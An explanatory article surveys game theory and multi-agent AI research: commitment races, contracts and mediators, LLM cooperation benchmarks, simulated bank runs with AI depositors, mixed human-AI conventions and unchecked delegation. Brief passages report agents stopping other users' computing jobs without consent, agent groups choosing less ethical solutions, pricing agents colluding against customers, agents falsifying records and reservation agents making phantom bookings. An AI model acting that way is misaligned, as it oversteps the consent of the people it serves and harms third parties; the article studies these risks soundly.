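Bad outcomes can remain stable even when good ones become stable. Two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium, and so are two programs that always follow the old rule in the two-rule example. According to Conitzer and Oesterheld, standard learning algorithms learn mutual defection in experiments with both program games and repeated games. Agents therefore still have to agree on an equilibrium, which is harder if they prefer different ones.

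In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz describe two companies that each choose a message format for their negotiating agents. The first prefers ordinary language and the second prefers structured messages. If they choose the same format, the company that prefers it gets 5 and the other gets 3. If they choose different formats, each gets −2.

A company that makes a binding commitment to its own format first can get its way, because the other then does best to adapt. Suppose the company that commits gets 5 and the one that adapts gets 3. If both commit, each gets −2, and if neither does, they toss a coin and average 4 each. Let *c* be the chance that the other company has already committed. Committing without checking is worth 5(1 − *c*) − 2*c* and waiting is worth 4(1 − *c*) + 3*c*, so committing is better if *c* is below one in six. If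 each company puts *c* at 10%, both commit and both get −2.

Software could make this problem worse, because a program can make a binding commitment before its owner knows what others are doing. Good intentions are not enough to prevent the problem. If two developers both train agents to be fair and to punish unfairness, but define fairness differently, their agents could end up punishing each other.

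Companies could avoid this by agreeing beforehand on how their agents will settle disputes. Conitzer and Oesterheld also describe a gradual approach modelled on disarmament, in which players take turns giving up options and verify each step before the next. AI developers could do this by adding code that rules out particular strategies. If players can rule out randomised strategies, this process can always lead to cooperation. Otherwise it sometimes can't, and working out whether it can is computationally hard in general.

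### Contracts, mediators and shared signals

A contract attaches payments to actions. Suppose two traders in the two-rule example agree that if only one of them follows the new rule, the other will pay that trader an amount *t*. Following the new rule alone is then worth *t* instead of 0, and following the old rule alone is worth 2 − *t* instead of 2. If *p* is the chance that the partner follows the new rule, a trader should follow it too if

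*p* > (3 − *t*)/5

With no payment, the threshold is 60%, as before. A payment of 1 lowers it to 40%. If the payment is above 3, the new rule is better whatever the partner does, so both traders follow it and nobody has to pay.

An outsider could achieve the same result by promising slightly more than 3 to anyone who follows the new rule and meets someone still following the old one. If everyone believes the promise, everyone switches and the outsider pays nothing. Madmon and Tennenholtz use a promise like this to get both companies to choose ordinary language. The promise works only if the companies trust that the outsider would pay.

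A mediator acts for everyone who delegates a decision to it, according to a plan it has published. In the two-rule example, it could follow the new rule for both traders if both delegate, and the old rule for a trader who delegates alone. A trader who would otherwise follow the old rule then loses nothing by delegating, whatever the partner does, and gains 1 if the partner delegates too. Delegating therefore removes the risk that keeps people on the old rule, that of following the new rule alone.

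A shared signal, such as the switching date discussed earlier, changes what traders expect but not their payoffs. It can therefore move everyone to the new rule, which is already an equilibrium, but it can't produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Tool in the two-rule example | When switching or delegating is worthwhile | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| None | More than 60% of partners follow the new rule | – |
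| Shared signal | More than 60% of partners follow the signal | A signal that everyone sees |
| Contract with a payment of 1 | More than 40% of partners follow the new rule | Enforceable payments |
| Contract with a payment above 3 | Always | Enforceable payments |
| Mediator | At least some partners delegate | Control over delegated decisions |

### How language models use these tools

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared contracts and mediators with repetition, where agents kept the same partner, and reputation, where they changed partners every round but could see each new partner's record. The researchers proved that all four can make cooperation an equilibrium, although defecting throughout remains one too.

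The experiments used GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each model was told to maximise its own points. In the mediator and contract conditions, each agent proposed a design, and then all agents voted on which to use. In the repetition and reputation conditions, agents saw the last three rounds, and each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another.

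The models played the Prisoner's Dilemma and three other dilemmas:

- In the public goods game, three players choose whether to contribute to a pot, which grows by half and is then shared equally.
- The Traveller's Dilemma is the undercutting game from the first section, with prices from 2 to 5 instead of quality levels.
- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with a second player, who decides whether to share the returns.

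The table scores these games from 0 (everyone defected) to 1 (everyone cooperated). The last column gives average points in a stag hunt, where the better equilibrium is worth 5.

| Tool | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's Dilemma | Trust game | Average | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 3.67 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 4.79 |
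| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 4.96 |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 4.89 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 4.71 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 4.33 |

Contracts and mediators did better than repetition mainly because of the public goods game and the Traveller's Dilemma. In those games, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round even when they would meet the same partners again. Repetition did best in the trust game.

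Tewolde suggests that contracts and mediators are easier for models to understand than repetition or reputation. A contract states how the payoffs change, and with a mediator an agent only has to decide whether to delegate. Repetition requires an agent to work out how its partner will react, and reputation also requires it to interpret the partner's record, which the models had difficulty doing. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record.

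The vote also helped, because one well-designed proposal was often enough for the whole group. Contracts did better than mediators because GPT-4o and Qwen did not consistently delegate, even when the group had elected a good mediator.

The differences between repetition, mediators and contracts nearly disappeared when Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common. Average scores rose to 0.99 with repetition and about 1.00 with mediators or contracts, but fell to 0.02 without any of them. This suggests that repetition can work well among capable agents, even when no one enforces an agreement.

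Contracts helped least in the stag hunt, the game most like the two-rule example. GPT-4o and Qwen averaged only about 3.5 points with contracts. Agents in a coordination game mainly need to know what others will do, and a complicated contract may make that harder to predict.

The models also gained unequally from contracts. In the four dilemmas, Gemini without reasoning earned 1.14 on average, more than it would have if everyone had cooperated, while Claude earned 0.56. The researchers found that Claude was sometimes too generous towards models that defected.

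The experiment made contracts and mediators easier to use than they would be in practice. The vote selected one contract, so agents did not have to choose between competing contracts on their own. The researchers' software enforced every contract at no cost, whereas companies would need someone to verify what their agents did and collect the payments.

### Mediating the choice of agents

Madmon and Tennenholtz argue that mediation should start before agents meet, when companies decide which agents to deploy. In one example, two companies negotiate a contract. Each can use a strong or a cheap model, and the second company can also give its agent a tool for checking market prices. In the only equilibrium, both companies use cheap models, the second company uses the tool, and each gets a payoff of 3.90. Strong models and no tool would give them 3.91 and 4.23, but neither company gains by switching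 alone.

If the platform bans the tool, both companies still choose cheap models, and their payoffs become 4.62 and 3.85. The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the second company is slightly worse off. The first company could compensate the second and still be much better off, but a ban alone doesn't require it to.

Madmon and Tennenholtz also used results from bargaining experiments with 13 older language models. When a platform limited two companies to Gemini models other than Gemini 1.5 Flash, their total payoff in equilibrium rose by about 11%. Allowing Gemini 1.5 Flash as well created another equilibrium, with a lower total than under no restriction. A mediator therefore needs accurate information about how the agents perform together. When the platform instead recommended pairs of models and gave companies vouchers for following its advice, the total rose by about 30%. The vouchers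 cost about a tenth of the original total.

One objection is that markets may correct such problems themselves, and that intervention could discourage useful experiments. Madmon and Tennenholtz accept that mediation sometimes does more harm than good and call for ways to identify when it is needed.

A more serious concern is who runs the mediator. In Madmon and Tennenholtz's examples, it is usually a platform, which may also sell models. A platform that limits companies to its own models might improve their bargaining, but it would also shut out its competitors. Madmon and Tennenholtz note that a mediator may pursue its own interests, and they recommend that mediators explain their decisions. An explanation would help companies detect a biased recommendation, but they would still have no alternative if every deal in their market went through the same platform.

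Mediation can also harm people outside the deal. The maker of the banned price-checking tool, for example, would lose sales. Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest requiring that no participant ends up worse off, or treating affected outsiders as players in the game. The first rule would block the tool ban unless the first company compensated the second, but it would not protect the toolmaker. The second would protect outsiders only if the mediator's designer included them.

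Some groups of agents would have good reason to exclude outsiders. For example, a mediator could charge the monopoly price if every seller delegates to it, and otherwise cut prices to cost. Any seller that refused to delegate would earn nothing, so the mediator could sustain a cartel even if the sellers competed only once.

Tewolde argues that tests of cooperation should therefore show who benefits and who bears the burdens. He proposes publishing a "mechanism card" for each tool, similar to the documents that AI companies publish about their models. It would describe what the tool requires, what researchers have proved about it and how it has failed in tests.

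## What happens to human institutions when AI agents act in them?

Designers can fit a contract or a mediator to the agents that will use it. But most institutions that AI agents are now entering are older and were built around human behavior. Banks are a first example, since a sound bank can fail just because its depositors expect it to.

### A bank with two equilibria

A bank lets depositors withdraw at any time, but it has put most of their money into long-term loans and can raise cash quickly only by selling assets at a discount. In 1983 Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed that such a bank can have two equilibria. Suppose 100 people have each deposited $100, and the bank can survive up to 60 withdrawals. Anyone who withdraws today gets $100. Anyone who waits gets $125 if the bank survives and nothing if it fails. (This ignores people at the back of the queue, who may get less.) Each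 depositor does better by waiting if everyone else waits, but by withdrawing if everyone else withdraws, because the bank then fails.

A depositor should wait only if they think the bank has at least an 80% chance of surviving. Deposit insurance removes the need for this judgement, because if the government guarantees each $100 deposit, waiting is never worse than withdrawing, whatever the others do. If everyone believes the guarantee, nobody rushes to withdraw and the government pays nothing.

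Without insurance, the model doesn't determine which equilibrium will occur. Economists sometimes attribute the outcome to a "sunspot", an event unrelated to the bank's finances that everyone takes as a sign that others will run. Rajan and Ruaño (2026), in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, object that supervisors cannot measure a sunspot or test a bank against one.

### How private information can settle the outcome

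Global games, in which each player has a slightly different estimate of the situation, offer a way to predict which equilibrium will occur. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin used them in 1998 to explain currency attacks, and Itay Goldstein and Ady Pauzner later applied them to bank runs.

Let *θ* be the largest share of deposits that the bank could pay out early and still survive. Nobody knows *θ*, but each depositor has a private estimate with a small error. If *θ* is below 0, the bank fails even if nobody withdraws, and if it is above 1, the bank survives even if everybody does. A depositor whose estimate is far below 0 therefore withdraws whatever the others do. A depositor with a slightly higher estimate expects many others to have estimates that low, and so withdraws too. The same argument then applies to slightly higher estimates still. Similar reasoning works downwards from depositors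 who are sure that the bank will survive. If the errors are small enough, the two chains of reasoning meet at a single cutoff estimate, below which depositors withdraw and above which they wait.

A depositor exactly at the cutoff doesn't know how their estimate ranks among the others. If there is little public information, they should treat every share of withdrawals from 0% to 100% as equally likely. The chance that withdrawals stay below *θ* is then *θ*. Waiting is worthwhile only if the bank has at least an 80% chance of surviving, so the bank survives only if *θ* is at least 0.8. The bank in the example has a *θ* of 0.6, so it fails, although everyone would have been better off if they had all waited. The same reasoning would lead people in the two-rule example to choose the old rule.

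Accurate public information can bring back the second equilibrium, because depositors then know what the others have seen. The standard model assumes that errors follow normal distributions and measures the precision of information as one divided by the square of its standard error. If public information has precision *α* and private information has precision *β*, there is only one equilibrium, whatever the public estimate, when

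*α*/√*β* ≤ √(2π) ≈ 2.5

To see why, let *θ*\* be the strength of the weakest bank that survives and *y* the public estimate. Two conditions must hold. At a bank of strength *θ*\*, the share of depositors below the cutoff must equal *θ*\*, and a depositor at the cutoff must put the chance of failure at 20%. Combining them gives

*α*(*θ*\* − *y*) − √*β* Φ⁻¹(*θ*\*) = √(*α* + *β*) Φ⁻¹(0.2)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. As *θ*\* increases, the first term rises at rate *α*, and the second pulls the left side down at a rate of at least √(2π) × √*β*. If *α* is no larger than that, the left side falls throughout, so only one value of *θ*\* can solve the equation. If *α* is larger, some public estimates allow three solutions.

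| Standard error of public information | Largest private error that guarantees one equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.100 |
| 0.10 | 0.025 |
| 0.05 | 0.006 |

Each time public information becomes twice as accurate, private information has to become four times as accurate to keep the outcome unique.

### Do shared models make information public?

Suppose depositors let AI agents decide whether to withdraw their money, and the agents use the same model and read the same news feed. An agent that knows this can infer the others' estimates from its own. Its estimate then works like public information, though nobody published it, and a run can again become self-fulfilling. This is an inference from the theory, and it depends on how similar the estimates are. Small private differences, for example from each customer's own records, can restore a single outcome. Rajan and Ruaño criticise global games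 for this sensitivity, because it is hard to measure who knows what while people exchange messages during a run.

Shared errors can also cause a run without any change in the cutoff. Suppose private errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, there is little public information, and the bank's *θ* is 0.9. The cutoff is then about 0.84. If errors are independent, about 12% of depositors get an estimate below the cutoff and withdraw, and the bank survives easily. If all depositors share one error and keep the same cutoff, there is a 12% chance that everyone withdraws and the bank fails.

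Hadfield and Koh expect copied agents to make correlated mistakes throughout the economy. For example, if shopping agents misjudge what their owners want in unrelated ways, the mistakes cancel out and prices still reflect demand. But if the agents all favour the same marketplace, prices become a worse guide to what people want.

Identical information can also be a problem when agents need to act differently. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that finished all eight of their jobs only if at least six chose resource A and at least two chose resource B. The agents in a group either all saw the same number or each saw a different one. One model's total requests for A barely changed between the two conditions, from 160 out of 216 with the same number to 158 with different numbers. But with different numbers,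 choices were mixed within groups, and nine of the 24 groups finished every job.

### Simulated bank runs

*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) simulated a bank with 15 depositors, all copies of the same model. Over 12 rounds, the depositors saw the bank's overall finances one round late and could not communicate. The bank would have survived if they had left their money in, but it failed in 77% of runs, and with four of the seven models tested it failed every time. In a similar test with lenders who could renew a company's loans or demand repayment, the company defaulted in 83% of runs.

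Bank failures fell to 26% when depositors could form a coalition. Members had to give notice before withdrawing and could see how much money the others had committed. The researchers also let the bank pay depositors to stay, but across their three financial settings, paid offers attracted about half as many early commitments as unpaid agreements or coalitions. Commitments helped most when many agents made them before others began to leave.

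These failure rates may be higher than real agents would produce. Each depositor reported a probability of withdrawing, and the software then used that probability to choose its action at random. A depositor that reported 5% in every round would have had a 46% chance of withdrawing at some point. The study also didn't compare copies of one model with a mixture of models, so it can't show that similarity caused the runs.

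Rajan and Ruaño used language models to simulate human depositors who could read one another's posts. When they connected a bank's depositors more closely, runs became more likely and faster, even though the bank's finances were unchanged. The risk of one bank's troubles spreading to another rose sharply once the rate at which information spilled over reached about 0.10. The simulation modeled people in the bank runs of March 2023, but AI agents that pass warnings to one another could create the same kind of connection.

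### When people and agents form a convention together

All the depositors in these simulations were programs. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 24-member groups of humans and AI agents. In each of 40 rounds, members met in random pairs and described the same abstract shape. They then saw their partner's description and a score for how similar it was to their own. Nobody knew which partners were AI agents. The table shows the average similarity of the final descriptions.

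| Share of AI agents | Strength of consensus |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.59 |
| 75% | 0.73 |

The agents' first descriptions were much more alike than people's, and agents changed theirs less. When there were only three agents, they appeared to adapt to the people. When agents made up a third or more of the group, people moved towards the agents more than the agents moved towards them, but at one-third and one-half neither side adapted fully. At 75%, the group agreed on the agents' way of describing the shape. Words such as "triangle" and "square" replaced words such as "rabbit" and "sit", and people were less satisfied with the result.

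The agents had some of the influence of a committed minority, although nobody had told them to act like one. When Chen and colleagues prompted agents that made up one-third of a group to stick to their own wording, consensus weakened by a further 9.6%. When they used a smaller model, which couldn't keep its wording consistent, consensus rose to 0.73.

People were less willing to adopt wording from partners they believed to be AI, except in the group with 75% agents. So hiding which members are AI removes a check on the agents' influence. But the experiment used one family of models, and the group with the most agents had only six people. Members of a group influence one another, so a few groups cannot establish the exact shares of agents at which the pattern changes.

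In *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026) used a mathematical model to find that an intermediate share of agents can be best. People in a network play the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours and tend to copy neighbours who do well. The agents are bots that occupy random places in the network, and people do not copy them. Neutral bots give their neighbours nothing, while reciprocating bots reward cooperators and give defectors nothing.

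In the main example, each member has four neighbours, and cooperating costs two-sevenths of what the neighbour gains. The formula in the paper gives these approximate long-run levels of cooperation among the people:

| Share of bots | Neutral bots | Reciprocating bots |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 42% | 42% |
| 10% | 47% | 58% |
| 40% | 55% | 78% |
| 90% | 51% | 55% |

Even neutral bots help cooperation, because they separate some cooperators from defectors who would exploit them. But too many bots also separate cooperators from one another, so cooperation can't spread. The formula is less accurate when bots outnumber people.

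An intermediate share of agents works best in this model but worst in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. The bots in the model have no convention for people to copy, whereas the agents in the experiment brought their own vocabulary. The best share therefore depends on what the agents do, and the model's figure of 40% to 50% is not a guide for groups in which agents and people imitate each other.

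### Teaching agents an existing norm

Agents can also learn a norm that people already follow. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 96 people play a game in which a pedestrian and a driver approach a crossing. Each could speed up or slow down at a cost. Whoever crossed first got a bonus, and both lost heavily if they collided. When five language models took over a player's decisions at key moments, they mostly did worse than people. Three raised the risk of collision without crossing first more often.

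Asking the models to infer the other player's intentions before acting did not solve the problem, although a similar prompt had helped GPT-4 in the restaurant game. Telling them to avoid risk made them too cautious. Yang and colleagues then compared good and bad encounters between people. In the good ones, it became clear early who would go first, one player claimed priority while the other yielded, and the player with the better starting position usually went first.

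Models that received these principles in their prompts coordinated better. The researchers then trained a smaller, faster model on this behaviour and had it play with people in real time. Pairs of the model and a person scored 43% more than pairs of people. The principles came from the game used for testing, so the result shows that agents can learn a particular norm, but not how well they would handle an unfamiliar one.

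### One agent for each user

Institutions also have to settle conflicts between people who want different things. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The users shared something scarce in each of three settings: researchers shared a computing budget, programmers needed their changes merged before a deadline, and urgent patients needed appointments at a full clinic.

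| Setting and measure | Model | One agent for all | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget, share of best possible value | Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Merging code, share of best possible value | Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, urgent patient seen and displaced patient rebooked | Claude Opus 5 | 84% | 71% |
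| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 74% | 65% |

The team agents in the table could message one another. In a fourth setting, where personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, a single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as a team did.

The causes differed between settings. In the computing-budget setting, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a good group result can hide treatment that users would object to. Among the personal assistants, the agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request but had read it in time in only 47% to 67% of cases.

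Simple rules closed much of the gap. At the clinic, the researchers told agents to book urgent patients the same day, act on what other callers told them and finish the booking before ending the call. Success rose to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5, above the single agent's results. When programmers' agents had the release manager's order of priority, Opus 5 teams did about as well without a leader as with one. Agents can use a known order of priority, like the property rule in the first section, to decide when to give way.

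Somebody still needs the authority to set the order, and Paliskara and colleagues warn that shared workspaces may have nobody with that authority. A single agent for everyone would have to decide whose request matters most, so it wouldn't be neutral either. Users may distrust it for the same reasons they may distrust a mediator.

Giving agents a common goal removes this conflict but can create another problem. In simulations of a consultancy and a software team, Anthropic found that groups of agents working towards one goal produced more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent.

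### How unchecked delegation can take over

An institution can also decline because its human members stop checking what agents do. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, describes this as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Everyone benefits if people check AI output before passing it on, but each person saves time by skipping the check. The paper gives the value of delegating without checking as

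*U*(*n*) = *P*(*n*)/*C* + *rn*

Here *n* is the number of people who delegate in this way, *P* is the quality of the results, *C* is the effort required and *r* is the benefit of working the same way as others. Above some value of *n*, quality falls as more people delegate, because errors build up and people lose the skills to spot them.

Hila gives no numbers, but an example shows how much depends on *r*. Let *n* now be the share of people who delegate without checking. Suppose delegating takes one unit of effort, and its quality falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.4 as *n* rises from 0 to 1. Checking takes two units and gives a quality of 1. Each option is worth its quality divided by its effort, plus *r* times the share of people who choose it. Delegating is then worth 0.9 − 0.5*n* + *rn*, and checking is worth 0.5 + *r*(1 − *n*). Everyone is 0.1 worse off if all delegate than if all check.

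| Benefit of matching others (*r*) | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | About 88% delegate and the rest check |
| 0.2 | Everyone delegates, whatever the starting point |
| 0.8 | Everyone delegates if more than 36% start that way; otherwise everyone checks |

Only the middle case is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The last case is a coordination game, which fits the idea of lock-in better because the outcome depends on how many people delegated at the start.

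The remedy depends on *r*. When *r* is 0.8, a profession could restore checking by getting everyone to change on the same day, and checking would then last without enforcement, but when *r* is 0.2, people would soon stop checking again. A lasting penalty of just over 0.2 for unchecked work would make checking worthwhile, but if inspectors caught only one case in ten, the penalty would have to exceed 2.

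Hila also expects mixed outcomes to last because people value different things, and some will always want to understand or verify an answer. On this account, open discussion can help by creating obligations within a group, while merely seeing colleagues delegate encourages others to do the same. In larger populations, institutions would have to require people to disclose their use of AI and keep records of where information came from. The model is conceptual, and Hila offers no data on which outcome is most likely.

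### Who enforces the rules?

A penalty works only if somebody has a reason to impose it. In 2022 Raphael Köster, Gillian Hadfield and colleagues trained simulated agents to forage for berries, including a poisonous kind that harmed them only after a delay. The agents learned to avoid it better when eating it was taboo and other agents punished violators. Adding a pointless taboo against a harmless berry helped them learn faster still, because it gave them more practice in punishing and complying. Because the researchers rewarded agents directly for punishing violators, the experiment shows that agents can learn to enforce a rule, but it doesn't explain why enforcement would otherwise be in their interest.

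Hadfield and Koh look to law to provide that incentive for agents in real markets. Markets rely on rules about property, contracts and liability, which assume that a court can identify who made a deal. One option is to register every agent to a person or company that is legally responsible for everything the agent does. But courts rarely hold people liable for acts they couldn't foresee or control, and it is hard to foresee what an agent will do when told simply to make money. Another option is to let people sue the agents themselves, which would require agents to have assets that a court could seize.

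Records of past conduct would let future partners avoid or punish agents that broke agreements. Hadfield and Koh ask whether an agent that broke a contract by accident should stay on a blacklist forever, and warn that agents may be able to erase or falsify their records. In one model they cite, cooperation always breaks down if long-lived players can manipulate their records. If an agent has a bad record, its owner could also replace it with a fresh copy, so records may need to cover the owner as well as the agent. Hadfield and Koh suggest that agents may need something like an occupational licence to work in law, finance or critical infrastructure.

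Norms that develop among agents may also affect people who have no part in making them. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, explore a scenario in which interacting agents in a welfare system produce an implicit form of social scoring. They present this as a possible risk and do not measure how likely it is.

### Can institutions adapt in time?

Hadfield and Koh doubt that existing economic models will predict how agents behave in markets. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue more broadly that developers train and test AI systems on data from before those systems were in use. Once a system is in use, people change their habits, organisations change their rules and other companies retrain their systems. A system can therefore do well in every test and still cause harm once others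 respond to it.

Trivedi and colleagues imagine competing reservation agents that make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, pricing programs raise prices to match the apparent demand, and people can't get a meal even though tables are empty. Each agent does its job, but together they ruin the booking system they all depend on. The researchers conclude that the more aggressively a system exploits a pattern, the sooner others will adapt and destroy that pattern.

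That conclusion holds only for some patterns. Restaurants lose when agents exploit their booking rules, so they have a reason to change the rules. When a driver keeps right because she expects others to, she strengthens the convention, because other drivers benefit from predictability. The argument is therefore strongest for competition over scarce goods and weakest for simple coordination.

One objection is that developers could train a system to predict how others will respond. Trivedi and colleagues answer that no past data exists on a world containing the new system, and that people who know about a prediction may react to it. They also argue that if a system simply worked out the result for people, even with perfect predictions, people couldn't challenge the decision or give their own reasons, and being able to do so is part of why they accept courts and elections.

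Others argue that competition and regulation will deal with uncooperative systems, because users will abandon them and governments will restrict them. Financial regulators, for example, have repeatedly changed their rules in response to algorithmic trading. Trivedi and colleagues accept that institutions adapt, but they argue that competition favours cooperation only when the parties meet repeatedly, can identify one another and can punish bad conduct before it does too much damage. AI agents often deal with strangers or through intermediaries, and the pricing experiments show that competing agents may also cooperate at their customers' expense.

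Speed is the hardest of these conditions to meet, because companies can update a model in days, while laws and professional habits take months or years to change. But an institution doesn't always have to react quickly if its rules are already in place. Deposit insurance takes effect before a run begins, so it works however fast depositors can move their money. The registration and record-keeping that Hadfield and Koh propose would also have to exist before a dispute arose. Such rules protect against dangers that somebody has foreseen, but institutions would still have to react to new forms of behaviour, such as the phantom bookings, after they appeared.
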